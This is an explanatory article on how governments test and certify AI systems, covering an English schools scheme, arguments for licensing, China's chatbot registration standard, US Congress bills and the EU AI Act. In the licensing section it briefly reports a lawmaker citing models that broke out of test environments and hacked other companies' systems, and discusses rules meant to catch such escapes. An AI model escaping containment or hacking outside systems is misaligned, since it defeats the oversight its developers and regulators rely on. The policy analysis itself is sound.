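# Government testing and certification of AI systems

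## How a testing and certification programme works

Governments test and certify AI systems through programmes in which a public body writes the criteria, runs the tests, issues the certificates or approves private firms to do this work. Aircraft, medicines and electrical goods have long gone through some mix of tests, audits and approvals, and the designers of AI programmes have adopted many of the same procedures and terms. The programmes vary widely. EU law requires some AI systems to be assessed before sale, Singapore accredits companies that test AI, and some governments test the most capable models without issuing a certificate. In November 2026 England's Department for Education proposed a certificate for the technology and AI products that schools buy, which is the worked example below.

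Testing, one of five activities that are easy to confuse, means running an AI system on chosen inputs and measuring what it does. Suppose a small company has built a maths tutoring chatbot for twelve-year-olds on a larger company's language model. A tester might send the chatbot two thousand messages, some written in the voice of a pupil looking for self-harm content, and count the bad replies. People usually call the same work evaluation when it is done on the underlying model. The developer, a hired laboratory or a government institute can do this work.

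An audit examines records and practices against stated criteria. For example, the auditor reads the company's risk assessment, interviews the staff who handle complaints and looks for evidence that they do so. Certification is a formal statement, by a body other than the developer, that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. It is normally based on tests or audits, but the certifying body must also judge whether the results meet the requirements.

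Accreditation bodies examine laboratories, auditors and certifiers to decide whether they are competent and impartial enough to do their work. Britain's accreditation body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). Licensing is a legal rule that nobody may release or use a system without a public authority's permission, as with medicines. A certificate can be a condition of a licence, but where no such rule exists, a company can go on selling without a certificate.

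In everyday usage, "accredited" has a looser meaning. A review of accreditation schemes for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, applies the word to products as well as to the bodies that assess them. British schools are familiar with a "filtering accreditation scheme" that, in the stricter vocabulary, certifies products. Anyone who reads that a supplier is "accredited" should check exactly what the assessor examined.

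### The chain of steps

A full programme runs through eight steps.

1. A public body or a standards committee writes a requirement, for example that the tutor must block content encouraging self-harm.
2. Specialists turn the requirement into a test method. They settle which messages to send, in which languages and how often, who scores the replies, and how many failures still count as a pass.
3. An assessor applies the method. Depending on the programme this is the developer's own staff, a private firm or a public institute.
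4. A certifier compares the findings with the requirement and decides. Under the international standard for product certifiers, the people who decide must be different from the people who did the evaluation.
5. The certifier issues a certificate, and often a mark that the developer may display. A useful certificate names the product, the version, the intended use and the requirements.
6. The certifier or the government enters the certificate in a public register, where a buyer can check that it is genuine and still valid.
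7. Surveillance begins. The certifier repeats some tests, reads complaints and looks at what the developer has changed.
8. If the product no longer meets the requirement, the certifier suspends or withdraws the certificate and corrects the register.

Programmes can leave steps out. A government institute that tests models and gives its findings to the developer stops after the third step. Some product certification schemes in other industries have no surveillance, so their certificates cover only the type of product that the laboratory tested. The hard parts for AI are the test method, because a language model can give different answers to the same question, and surveillance, because developers change their products often.

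The people who carry out these steps follow standards from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. ISO/IEC 17025 is for laboratories and covers valid methods, competent staff and proper reporting of results. ISO/IEC 17065 is for bodies that certify products, processes and services, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 is for bodies that certify an organisation's management systems. ISO/IEC 17011 is for accreditation bodies. According to the review for Ofcom, regulators typically appoint the outside assessor, who qualifies under a standard such as ISO/IEC 17065.

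All of these standards are general. ISO/IEC 17025, for example, applies both to a laboratory that measures lead in drinking water and to one that tests whether chatbots can be tricked. Accreditation is therefore good evidence that a laboratory competently carries out the methods within its accredited scope, but much weaker evidence that those methods are the right ones. For many properties of AI systems, nobody has yet agreed on a method. The supply of assessors is also a difficulty. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology addressed it in the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a policy paper on building a market in outside checks of AI. UKAS is developing an accreditation approach for AI.

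### What a certificate can be about

The company that makes the maths tutor could show a school four quite different documents, each of them genuine.

The company could show a certificate for how it manages AI. The relevant standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023 and which UKAS describes as the first international standard for AI management systems. To meet it, an organisation adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audits itself, and corrects the problems it finds. A certifier then sends auditors to check that the organisation does all this. UKAS accredits those certifiers under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, so certification doesn't require anyone to test the tutor itself. A company with a lax policy on what its chatbot may discuss with children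 can pass as well as one with a strict policy, provided that it assesses its risks and follows its own procedures. A certificate also has a stated scope, which may cover only part of the company's business.

To prevent this confusion, ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certifiers to let clients put a management certificate's mark on a product or its packaging, or use it in any other way that suggests the product itself conforms. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can still be useful to a school, because a company that keeps a risk register and follows up complaints is more likely to notice and fix problems with its tutor. But the school would be relying on the company's diligence, not on any measurement of the product.

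The second possible document concerns the language model inside the tutor. Results for a model apply only in part to a product built on it, because the tutor's maker has added instructions, filters, a user interface and perhaps time limits, any of which can make the product safer or less safe than the model alone. Some faults also lie in the model itself, where the tutor's maker cannot fix them. The Department for Education accepts in its safety standards for generative AI that some requirements "need to be met further up the supply chain", but it still makes the supplier who deals with the school responsible for assuring that they are met.

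A certificate for the product in a stated use comes closest to what the school wants to know. The use determines the requirements. The Department's standards list eight educational uses, including lesson planning, personal tutoring and school administration. The requirement to filter harmful content applies to learner-facing products, including tutors and writing aids. The examples given for the rules against handing pupils finished answers include tutors but not writing aids. A company that used the same model in both products could face different tests for each.

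Last, the company could show a report from an accredited laboratory. The accreditation applies to the laboratory, not the product, so a properly written report may still record that the product failed.

### A worked example: the English scheme for schools

England's proposal to certify education technology followed a report in which the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, found recurring compliance gaps in education technology. When the plan became public in October 2026, few details were available, and Kenney (2026), in *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'*, reported that it was unclear whether companies would have to take part. The Department for Education then opened a consultation on a scheme to certify the safety of education technology and AI products in England. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reported on 10 November that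 the Department would run the scheme itself and that certification would depend on whether products meet safety requirements.

The proposal sorts products into four categories. Lucas reported that it would cover management information systems (the databases in which schools keep pupil records) and filtering tools, and Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) also lists AI tutoring tools and platforms for pupils with special educational needs and disabilities. Some of these products are conventional software. Auditors have dealt for years with the security and privacy of databases like those holding pupil records, whereas an AI tutor raises questions about what it will say to a child.

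The Department can draw the requirements from its existing product safety standards, *Generative AI* (2025). It first published them in January 2025, and a year later added four headings: cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. *Generative AI in Education* (2026), a slide presentation on how they came about, describes literature reviews, interviews with experts, a ministerial meeting with technology companies, and discussions in schools with more than 1,000 pupils. The standards now have thirteen headings, and many of the entries are unusually concrete, which helps because the consultation's broader aims need breaking down before anyone can test them. Tes reported, for example, that companies would have to design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children". A laboratory can't measure that as it stands, but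 it can test whether a chatbot tells a pupil that nobody else will understand, which the standards rule out.

The standards set expectations but mostly do not specify a method. The table pairs some expectations in *Generative AI* with illustrative checks that an assessor could plausibly run. These checks are not part of the Department's text.

| Expectation | Possible check | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
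| Filtering holds for the whole conversation and copes with several languages, images and common misspellings | Long scripted conversations with the forbidden request placed early, late and misspelt | Testing |
| No full solutions by default; a full solution only after a genuine attempt by the learner | A bank of homework questions from a simulated pupil who refuses to try | Testing |
| Hard time limits that the learner cannot bypass | Running a session past the limit, then trying to get back in from another device | Testing |
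| Signs of distress lead to support and, where appropriate, an alert to the school's safeguarding lead | Simulated pupils with and without signs of distress, to count both missed cases and false alarms | Testing |
| A data protection impact assessment during development and throughout the product's life | Reading the assessment and its later revisions | Audit |
| Child mental health expertise in the design, and a published crisis protocol | Examining staff records, meeting notes and the protocol | Audit |

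The time limit is a simple pass-or-fail test. Filtering is harder to assess, because the standards call for products to block harmful content "effectively and reliably" but give no figure. Suppose that pupils across the country send a tutor a million messages a day, that one in a thousand seeks something harmful, and that the filter stops 99% of those. Ten harmful replies a day still get through. Whoever writes the scheme's criteria will have to decide whether that is a pass, with little help from the standards. Some of the requirements are also in tension. Products should monitor how much each pupil confides in them and report worrying patterns to staff, yet store as little personal data as possible, so an assessor would need to check the alerts and the stored data together.

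Audits of documentation are cheaper and more familiar than testing, but the EDDS Institute argued against building a scheme mainly on them in written evidence to a parliamentary committee. The institute, which audited ten education technology platforms in 2025 and 2026, said that existing approaches rely on documentation and do not test whether systems operate safely in real conditions. It called for independent audits of how systems behave. The institute carries out such audits itself, so it has an interest in this recommendation. The table still supports its argument, because reading documentation would not show whether the tutor gives away homework answers.

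Under the proposal, the Department would be responsible for the rules and run the scheme, which would charge fees, while accredited assessors would examine products. This is a common division of work, and accreditation gives some assurance about the assessors. The scheme would depend on having enough assessors who can test a chatbot with simulated children, a much rarer skill than reading a privacy policy.

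A certificate's meaning for a school would depend on how narrowly its scope is defined. The UK Safer Internet Centre's existing scheme for school filtering products is a precedent. It assesses suppliers against established standards, but Powell explains in *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone* that it covers filtering and not monitoring, and that it "is not a guarantee", so schools still have to test and review what they use. A certificate for an AI tutor would need to state similar limits, including the age group, use and version it covers, and any public register would need to list them too. Versions also matter for the surveillance of certified products. *Generative AI* already calls on developers to test each new version or model before release. The scheme would have to settle which new versions or models an outside assessor must reassess, and which failures would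 lead to a product losing its certificate.

The scheme would be voluntary at first, but the Department could put strong pressure on companies through statutory guidance, which schools have a legal duty to take into account. For example, schools "must have regard" to its main safeguarding guidance, and Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, inspects against it, according to Eduverse's *England — Keeping children safe in education 2026 (online safety chapter)*. That guidance already makes governors responsible for appropriate filtering and monitoring, with a yearly review, which affects what schools demand from suppliers. If such guidance pointed schools towards certified products, a company without a certificate would lose sales even though no law required it to apply. A company that lost its certificate would lose sales too, which gives the last step of the chain some force. Lucas reported that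 ministers may make participation a legal requirement if too few companies come forward. The certificate would then work much like a licence to sell to schools.

The plan allows 18 months to build the scheme, so even if work had begun on the day the consultation opened, the scheme would not be ready before May 2028. The Department added four of the thirteen headings in its own standards in the twelve months to January 2026, so those drafting the scheme's criteria should expect to revise them before the first product passes.

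### Five views on what to build

Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how much of this chain the state should build and how much legal force it should have. Five views stand out:

- The state should examine the most capable AI systems before release and forbid the release of any that it has not approved.
- The law should set requirements for risky uses of AI, and assessors whom the state has approved should check that products meet them.
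- Certificates should be voluntary, and developers should seek them because buyers and insurers value them.
- Governments should test AI systems themselves and share what they find, without certifying anything.
- Nobody should certify AI systems yet, because the available tests cannot support the assurance that a certificate gives.

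## The case for state approval before release

People who favour licensing want governments to treat the most capable AI systems as they treat new medicines. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. China has required something close to a licence for public chatbots since 2023. By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three proposals that would let the government block a dangerous model.

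### Why advocates want a licence

Recalls, fines and lawsuits come after the harm, and some of the harms that worry advocates of prior approval can't be undone. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can't recall the copies that people have downloaded, so if the model turns out to be useful for designing a pathogen, taking down the download page achieves very little. A developer can more easily switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but that won't reverse an attack that somebody has already carried out with the model's help.

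Developers also bear only part of the cost of a disaster. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could release a model now or spend three more months testing it. Releasing now would bring in an extra $500 million but add a one-in-a-thousand chance of $2 trillion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $2 billion, so for society the early release is a net loss in expectation. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $100 million, and it gains at least $400 million in expectation by releasing early. Stricter liability helps only up to the point of bankruptcy.

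Advocates add that only a government can do some of the testing properly. To judge whether a model would help someone build a chemical weapon, a tester needs to know where amateurs usually fail, and governments classify much of that knowledge. Governments can also compel developers to give access, whereas private testers see only what developers agree to show them. In September 2026 the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined other organisations in telling Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI 2026). They asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits.

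Politicians who support such rules rely heavily on the industry's record. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, recalled how Congress had left social media companies to regulate themselves. He called for independent monitors inside AI companies. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs cited models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, put the burden of proof on developers, saying they should "show they've done their homework before those systems go into wide use". Without a licensing requirement, a regulator who suspects a danger has to prove it while the product is already on sale.

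The incidents are good evidence for outside scrutiny but weaker evidence for a licence that applies only at release, because a model can escape from a test environment before it is released. A rule meant to prevent such escapes has to apply earlier, when the developer first uses the model internally. ARI and the other signatories asked for examination before both internal and external deployment.

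### How approval would work

An approval procedure needs a rule for who must apply. The rule for medicines is simple, since anyone who wants to sell a substance as a treatment needs permission. For AI, lawmakers have mostly used the size of the training run or of the developer. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July 2026, the bill would require anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to give the government transparency and incident reports. Such a developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months would also have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. The bill has a further tier for "very large" developers.

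The number of operations used to train a model is easy to count but is a poor measure of danger. As training methods improve, developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models. Spending thresholds would miss a small company that adapts someone else's powerful model. A trigger based on capability, such as a score on a hacking test, would track danger better, but somebody would have to test the model to find out whether the rule applies.

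Next the developer files its evidence. Manufacturers produce most of the evidence for medicines and aircraft too. A drug company runs the clinical trials, after getting permission to start them, and FDA staff then check the analysis and inspect trial sites. An aircraft maker agrees with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) early on which rules the design must meet and how the company will prove that it does. An AI developer might submit its own test results, a description of the safeguards, an explanation of how it protects the weights from theft, and a plan for monitoring the model in use. Agreeing on the methods beforehand would be worth copying, because it stops a developer from choosing its tests after seeing the results.

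The authority, or a body it has approved, would then run its own tests. The testers would need more access than a customer has, such as a version of the model without its refusals and filters, to learn what a thief could do with stolen weights. They would also need time, computing power and people who can tell a useful answer about a pathogen from one that only sounds confident.

The authority could then approve the model, refuse it, or approve it with conditions. It could let a developer offer a model through its own website but forbid publication of the weights, or restrict the strongest hacking functions to vetted customers. The analogy with medicines is weakest at this stage, because the FDA judges whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular medical condition, and a general-purpose model has no such specific use. Aviation guidance sets the acceptable chance of a catastrophic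 system failure at around one in a billion per flight hour, but nobody can calculate such a figure for a language model. An AI authority would have to settle for a weaker finding, for instance that capable testers tried hard and got no significant help from the model with a list of specified harms. It would also have to say which later changes need fresh approval. Medical device regulators have eased this problem by approving some changes in advance.

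A developer that is denied approval needs a way to appeal. When the FDA turns down a drug, it tells the company what is wrong with the application, and the company can ask for a hearing and eventually go to court. This process is slow for an AI model that competitors may overtake within months. Classified evidence makes an appeal even harder, because a company can't rebut a test whose contents it isn't allowed to see. Courts handle similar problems in other security cases by admitting lawyers with clearances, and an AI appeal body would probably have to do the same.

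### China's registration system

China has the fullest working version of approval before release. Its legal basis is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other departments issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August. Article 17 requires providers of services offered to the public that could shape opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and register with the regulator. In practice, officials examine the application, although the Chinese term for registration means "filing" and suggests mere notification. A provider that launches without registering risks a penalty.

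The provider tests its own service or hires a firm to do it, then submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, with supporting material such as its test questions and list of blocked keywords. Officials there review the file and try the service themselves before passing the application to the national office. Successful services appear in a public list with a registration number. An app that only calls a registered model goes through a lighter procedure.

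Providers are measured against a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, not mandatory, but a provider that ignored it would struggle to register. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, and seven are infringements of people's rights, including privacy. The last two are inaccurate or unreliable answers in specialised services such as medical information.

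A provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. It needs two more banks to check refusals. The standard sets these minimums:

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the content acceptable? | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
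| Does the service refuse what it should refuse? | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer what it should answer? | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The requirement in the last row prevents a provider from passing with a chatbot that refuses every question. Its test questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so the chatbot has to discuss sensitive matters without saying anything forbidden. Reviewers also read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, of which at least 96% must be acceptable.

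These thresholds are clear, unlike the phrase "effectively and reliably" in the English school standards. They are also fairly lenient, since a service could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. On a test of only 300 questions, a service that would refuse 93% of forbidden requests in the long run has about a one-in-ten chance of scoring 95% or better. A provider that does its own testing can also draw another sample and try again, though the officials' own checks offer some protection against that.

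China's Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. So a government can put hundreds of AI services a year through an approval procedure without halting the market. But the Chinese system is much weaker evidence that approval would prevent the disasters American advocates worry about. The 31 risks it covers mostly concern what a service says and whose rights it infringes, and the pass marks don't measure whether a model can break into a computer network. Only services available to the public need registration, so a company can use a model internally without registering it, even if it is far more capable than a registered chatbot.

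### Three proposals in the US Congress

American proposals target the most capable models. An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models and the chips and cloud services behind them. The number of serious proposals grew in 2026, as did the powers they contained. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three that were live on 4 December. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and give the government power to block dangerous models.

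| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests | What the government could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Independent verification organisations | Any covered model that lacks approval for release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House, with one Republican among its three sponsors | Government evaluators inside the companies | A model that the Commerce Secretary finds unacceptably dangerous |
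| FRONTIER Act, as revised | House proposal led by Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Independent verification organisations | A dangerous model, but without binding federal safety standards |

Only the MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, is strictly a licensing law. The other two work more like a veto. The difference matters most when the regulator is slow or short of staff, because a developer has to wait for a licence but can release a model that the regulator hasn't acted to veto. Hashim and colleagues describe the Act as in effect formalising the Trump administration's existing approach, although the presidential order of June 2026 had made federal testing voluntary.

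The SAFE AI Act nonetheless goes further than the MONITOR Act. The government's own staff would test models before companies used them internally, which addresses the concern about models escaping from test environments. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within stated limits. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. No medicines regulator has a similar power. The FDA, for example, can refuse to approve a drug but doesn't control how fast companies discover new ones.

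The FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three, though the July version still has penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). One violation that lasted a year could therefore cost a developer $365 million. Developers would have to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the time they deploy it. The Commerce Department would license the independent verification organisations, so they, like the developers, would answer to the regulator.

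Most of these measures would not start quickly. Under the SAFE AI draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would wait 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem. If Congress had passed the draft in December 2026, those measures would have begun in June 2028. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts both depend on independent verification organisations, so neither testing regime could fully work until the government had vetted enough of them.

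A more immediate obstacle is that Congress's two-year term ends on 3 January 2027, and bills it hasn't passed by then lapse. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was still before a House committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. The SAFE AI Act was still a draft, whose text the sponsors released on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Supporters of the two bills will have to introduce them again.

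The proposals had also changed a good deal in six months on whether federal law should override state laws such as California's. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. In September, Senate negotiators were still combining a power to block models with an override of state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. A developer could therefore complete the federal procedure and still face further requirements in a state, which pleases safety advocates but weakens one of the industry's main reasons for accepting federal regulation.

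### The objections and the replies

Delay is the most obvious objection. The FDA normally aims to decide on a new drug about ten months after accepting the application, and newer models may overtake a frontier model in that time. Delay can also weaken security, apart from the general burden of certification that opponents of any certificate stress. A model that is good at breaking into networks is also good at finding the holes that defenders need to close, so holding it back can leave those holes open longer. The US government also cannot stop a developer abroad from publishing weights that anyone can download.

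Advocates reply that a high threshold for requiring approval would leave only a few models a year to examine, and that the law can set deadlines. Deadlines help only if the law also specifies what happens when the regulator misses one. Automatic approval would give developers a reason to file a confusing application and wait, but if the model stays blocked, the deadline has little effect. The objection about foreign models is harder to answer. A licence would still cover the large domestic developers and could restrict the companies that host a foreign model, but it would protect less as the gap between licensed and freely downloadable models narrows.

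State approval also depends on who in government would do the work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill created its regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in a single line of the definitions. That official would have to write the rules for safety frameworks, license the verification organisations, regulate their conflicts of interest and define what counts as a substantial modification. Even skilled staff would need working methods. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, found that the framework's severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits relied on methods that did not yet exist.

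One reply is to use private verification organisations, which would bring in more testers. Aviation shows the danger of relying on them too much. Before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the FAA had delegated much of the safety work on the plane to Boeing's own employees and had not fully understood its flight-control software. Independent organisations would be further from the developer than Boeing's employees were from Boeing, but the government would still need enough expertise to notice when one of them was wrong. Another reply is to start testing now and write the permanent rules later. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill would have set up a federal evaluation programme and given the responsible secretary 360 days from enactment to recommend a permanent system based on what the programme had learned. This reply seems more convincing, although it leaves a gap until the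 permanent rules are in place. The 18-month wait in the SAFE AI draft also looks less unreasonable, since the government would have to hire and train evaluators before sending them into the companies.

A government that can block models can use that power to punish companies it dislikes. China's standard shows how easily political criteria fit into a safety test, since its first group of risks includes speech against the state. In the United States, the president can fire the Commerce Secretary at will, and "unacceptably dangerous" can be interpreted broadly. Jacobs described the emergency authority in the SAFE AI Act as "targeted", for models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and the sponsors promise due process. A law would be much harder to abuse if it named the harms that can justify a block, required the Secretary to give written reasons and provided a quick appeal to a judge.

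Finally, critics suspect that licensing would protect large companies, because established developers can afford lawyers and testers and a new competitor may not be able to. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act responded in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, saying that duties tied to heavy spending on AI research would leave smaller innovators alone. The $1 billion threshold in the July version supports that claim for the heavier duties. The big developers have also not simply backed strict rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged a draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers to be much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that incumbents want a demanding licence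 to keep others out, though it fits a milder suspicion that they want rules they already meet.

A spending threshold does not help developers who publish their weights, whatever their size. If approval depends on being able to withdraw a model or monitor its users, only companies that keep their models on their own servers can comply. Advocates can defend that result because nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded. The requirement would still favour one way of doing business over another, and the companies that gain include some of the largest in the industry.

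## The case for legal requirements checked by approved assessors

A licence for frontier models would do nothing about a badly made hiring tool that runs on a small model. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates such tools much as the EU regulates toys, lifts and medical devices. Legislators write general requirements, and standards bodies work out the technical detail. The maker then checks the product before sale or, in some cases, pays a notified body (an assessor designated by a member state) to check it. The EU has divided the work this way since 1985, as the European Commission noted in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

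Supporters of this approach argue that it divides the work according to what each party knows. A parliament can decide that software for ranking job applicants must be accurate and must not rest on biased data, but it isn't equipped to design the test and can't amend the law whenever test methods improve. Engineers on a standards committee can design the test and keep it up to date. The maker already has the product, the data and the test results, so most products don't need to wait for a government review. The duties also depend on what a system is for, so a modest model used for a sensitive task gets more scrutiny than a powerful one that writes advertising copy.

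### From classification to the CE mark

From 2 December 2027, a company selling software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants will have to take seven steps before it puts a new product of this kind on the EU market.

It begins by classifying the system. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside check under EU product law, or if its use appears in a list called Annex III. The list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Ranking job applicants falls under employment. A company can take its system out of the high-risk category by showing that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only converts CVs into a standard format. The company must still record its reasoning and register the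 system. Systems that profile people don't qualify for this exemption, and a tool that scores applicants profiles them. The boundaries of the high-risk category are still hard to draw, and the Commission had issued draft guidelines on them by June 2026, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox.

The company next sets up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data handling, incident reports and staff responsibilities. Then it compiles a technical file that describes the tool's purpose, training data, test methods and test results, and includes instructions for employers who use the tool.

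If the tool runs on another company's language model, the supplier holds some of this information. The amended Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the two companies to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will give. Someone who repurposes a finished system, such as by turning a general chatbot into a hiring tool, takes on the maker's duties, but the original supplier need not help if it had clearly specified that its system should not be changed into a high-risk one.

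The fourth step is the assessment. For a hiring tool this is "internal control", which the company carries out without an outside assessor. The company verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, that the file shows the tool meeting the requirements, and that its staff developed the tool as the file describes. Suppose the company's tests show that the tool shortlists 30% of qualified men and 24% of qualified women. The Act requires developers to examine their data for bias and to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it sets no limit on the gap between groups. The company decides whether a six-point gap is acceptable and records its reasons, though it could still lose a case under discrimination law.

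The remaining steps are mostly paperwork. The company signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking legal responsibility for the claim that the tool complies, and keeps the declaration for ten years. It adds the CE mark, in digital form for software. Finally, it registers itself and the tool in a publicly searchable EU database.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

Another company sells cameras that compare the faces of people entering a stadium with a list of banned fans. Annex III covers this system under biometrics, though data protection law may still forbid a particular stadium from using it. (Software that only checks a traveller's face against their own passport is exempt.) The company follows the same seven steps as the hiring company, except that at the fourth it may assess itself only if it has followed harmonised standards or common specifications (substitutes written by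 the Commission) for the requirements that apply to the system. Otherwise it has to go to a notified body.

The notified body examines the company's quality management system and its technical file. It can see the training and test data, demand further tests, and run its own if the company's tests don't satisfy it. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model. If the system passes, the body issues a certificate and continues to audit the company. The company puts the body's identification number beside the CE mark. When the buyer is a police or immigration authority, a public supervisor acts as the notified body.

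| What the company makes | Who checks it before sale | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition, emotion recognition and other listed biometric systems | A notified body, unless the maker has followed harmonised standards or common specifications for the system's requirements | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems for hiring, schools, credit and the other uses in Annex III | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
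| AI safety components in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product names, which may be the maker | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | Nobody from outside, but the Commission can evaluate them later | Already in force |

Of the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones can require an outside assessor. Legislators explained in the Act's preamble that outside assessment should start small because existing certifiers had gained their experience in product safety, and the risks in Annex III are of a different kind. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to hiring tools and the rest of the list if internal control works badly and enough assessors are available. Stricter EU rules on medical devices had already left too few notified bodies for the work, and in 2023 legislators had to extend the deadlines for older devices, in some cases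 to the end of 2028.

For AI built into other products, the law on that product determines whether an outside check is required. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the check if it follows harmonised standards. A manufacturer whose product contains AI keeps that option only if it also follows standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system. This arrangement no longer covers machinery, because legislators decided in 2026 to move the AI requirements for machines into the law on machinery.

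Assessors for the new work have been slow to appear. A body may assess only the types of AI system for which a national authority has designated it under the Act, and those authorities started late. As a temporary measure, notified bodies that already work under product laws such as the one on medical devices may assess the AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026 if they meet certain conditions. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for such products begin. This measure doesn't help the stadium company, because those product laws don't cover stand-alone face-recognition software. A notified body would still do the assessment if a developer built the software on its own general-purpose model. The Commission's AI Office would then be responsible for the assessment, but the amended Act requires the Commission to give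 the work to notified bodies.

### What following a standard achieves

A company may prove that it complies with the Act in any way it can, but following a harmonised standard gives it a legal advantage. Once the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company following it meets the requirements that the standard covers. In its guidance on AI standards, the Commission describes this presumption of conformity as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities, who have to disprove conformity.

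Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the AI standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. The Commission sends them a request that names the legal requirements to cover, and its officials attend the meetings but do not draft or vote. Each standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act. After the national standards bodies approve the text, the Commission decides whether it reflects the law well enough to cite.

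By October 2026, one standard, EN 18286:2026, had been adopted and cited. It sets out the quality management system that the Act requires of makers of high-risk systems, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as the first standard in support of the Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it became applicable on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The Commission announced the citation five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

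The hiring company can benefit from this standard, because an authority that doubted the company's procedures would have to show what was wrong with them. The presumption covers only procedures, not the accuracy or fairness of the ranking. The standard helps the stadium company less. That company can do without a notified body only if it follows standards for the system itself, such as those for data, human oversight and accuracy, and this standard is for managing a company. The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including quality management. If the others are ready before December 2027, a company that follows them all will be able to assess its own face-recognition system. Finishing the standards would therefore make assessments more exact, but it would also make outside assessment optional for the only uses in Annex III that can now require it.

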